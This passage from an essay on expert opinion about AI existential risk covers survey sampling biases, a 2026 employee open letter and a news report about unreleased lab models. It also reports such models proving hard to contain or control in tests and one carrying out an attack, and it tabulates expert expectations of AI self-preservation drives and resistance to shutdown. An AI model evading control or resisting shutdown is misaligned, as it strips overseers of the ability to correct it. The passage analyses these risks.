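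The choice of respondents can matter even more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that audience members at a Harvard event, asked a version of the AI Impacts extinction question before it began, gave a median answer between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The organisers had changed the question slightly, and AI had advanced since the researchers answered it, but people who attend an event about extinction are also more likely than most to expect it.

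Expert panels have a milder version of this problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited experts through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and 111 of the 350 people they invited completed the survey. Aguirre's Future of Life Institute supported the work. The answers could still be right, but people who think AI is overrated had less reason to spend up to 50 minutes on the survey.

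Experts on AI risk also have no proven record of predicting events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges this and cites research showing that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. That record may not make superforecasters more reliable on this subject, because they earned it on questions that were settled within months or a few years, and nobody has yet been able to test a forecast about a superintelligence.

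### Testimony from inside the laboratories

People who work on the most advanced models have seen things that survey respondents haven't. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote its warning of "a real risk" that AI development "accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools to deliberately pace automated AI development.

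The signatories did not ask for an immediate halt, and they gave no probability. Their letter carries weight because they were asking for limits on an industry that pays them. A sceptic could reply that the leading companies have the least to lose from a slower race, and that they also advertise their product when they call it uncontrollably powerful. Those motives may explain some executives' statements better than they explain the signatures of a thousand engineers.

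On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the article, both companies had models far beyond their public ones, and these internal models had proved hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought this could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

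OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow down releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that a model isn't safe just because it stays inside the company. An unreleased model carried out most of July's attack, which supports Anthropic's point.

If the report is accurate, it supports the pessimists more strongly than any survey median does, because it concerns the behaviour of existing models, which are presumably still short of superintelligence. It also gives the optimists some support, since the doubts arose from tests and both companies said they were prepared to wait. But journalists hear from the employees who are willing to talk, and outsiders can't examine the tests. It would be just as informative to know what share of staff disagree, and why.

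### Where optimists and pessimists part

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. The other group saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

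The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
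| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than the others to expect a drive for self-preservation, but they were far more doubtful that people could switch the machine off. So the groups differed less over whether a machine would resist than over whether its resistance would matter, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between intelligence and power. But safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship to which Field belonged, so the exact size of the gaps means little.

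The least worried experts also knew least about AI safety. The most worried knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Omohundro's chess robot. Field concludes that safety researchers should start by explaining their basic concepts. That seems sensible, but the lack of worry could instead explain the lack of knowledge, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

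Experts have disagreed partly about how soon powerful AI would arrive, and that disagreement may be shrinking. In Field's survey, 42% thought AGI was too distant to worry about and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. Dismissing AGI as distant and doubting existing methods have both been much harder to defend since November 2026, when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But agreement about speed need not produce agreement about control, since believers in the dominance and extinction doctrines already expect much the same pace of progress. As an example of dominance believers' confidence about control, Amadori and colleagues cite OpenAI's announcement of a plan to solve the main technical problems within four years, though OpenAI admitted there that success was not guaranteed.

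Experts also disagree about whether people would get a warning. The optimists' plan to test each step before taking the next depends on one, and so does any rule for shutting down an AI after an alarm. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked whether reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI, 39% of respondents were confident and 39% were sceptical. Only 5% were very confident.

The statement about turning AIs off also combines the belief that the AI would stop with the belief that people could cope without it. These matter separately for infrastructure. A port manager might agree with the statement in the AI's first year but disagree in its tenth because the port had come to depend on the AI, even if they still believed it would stop.
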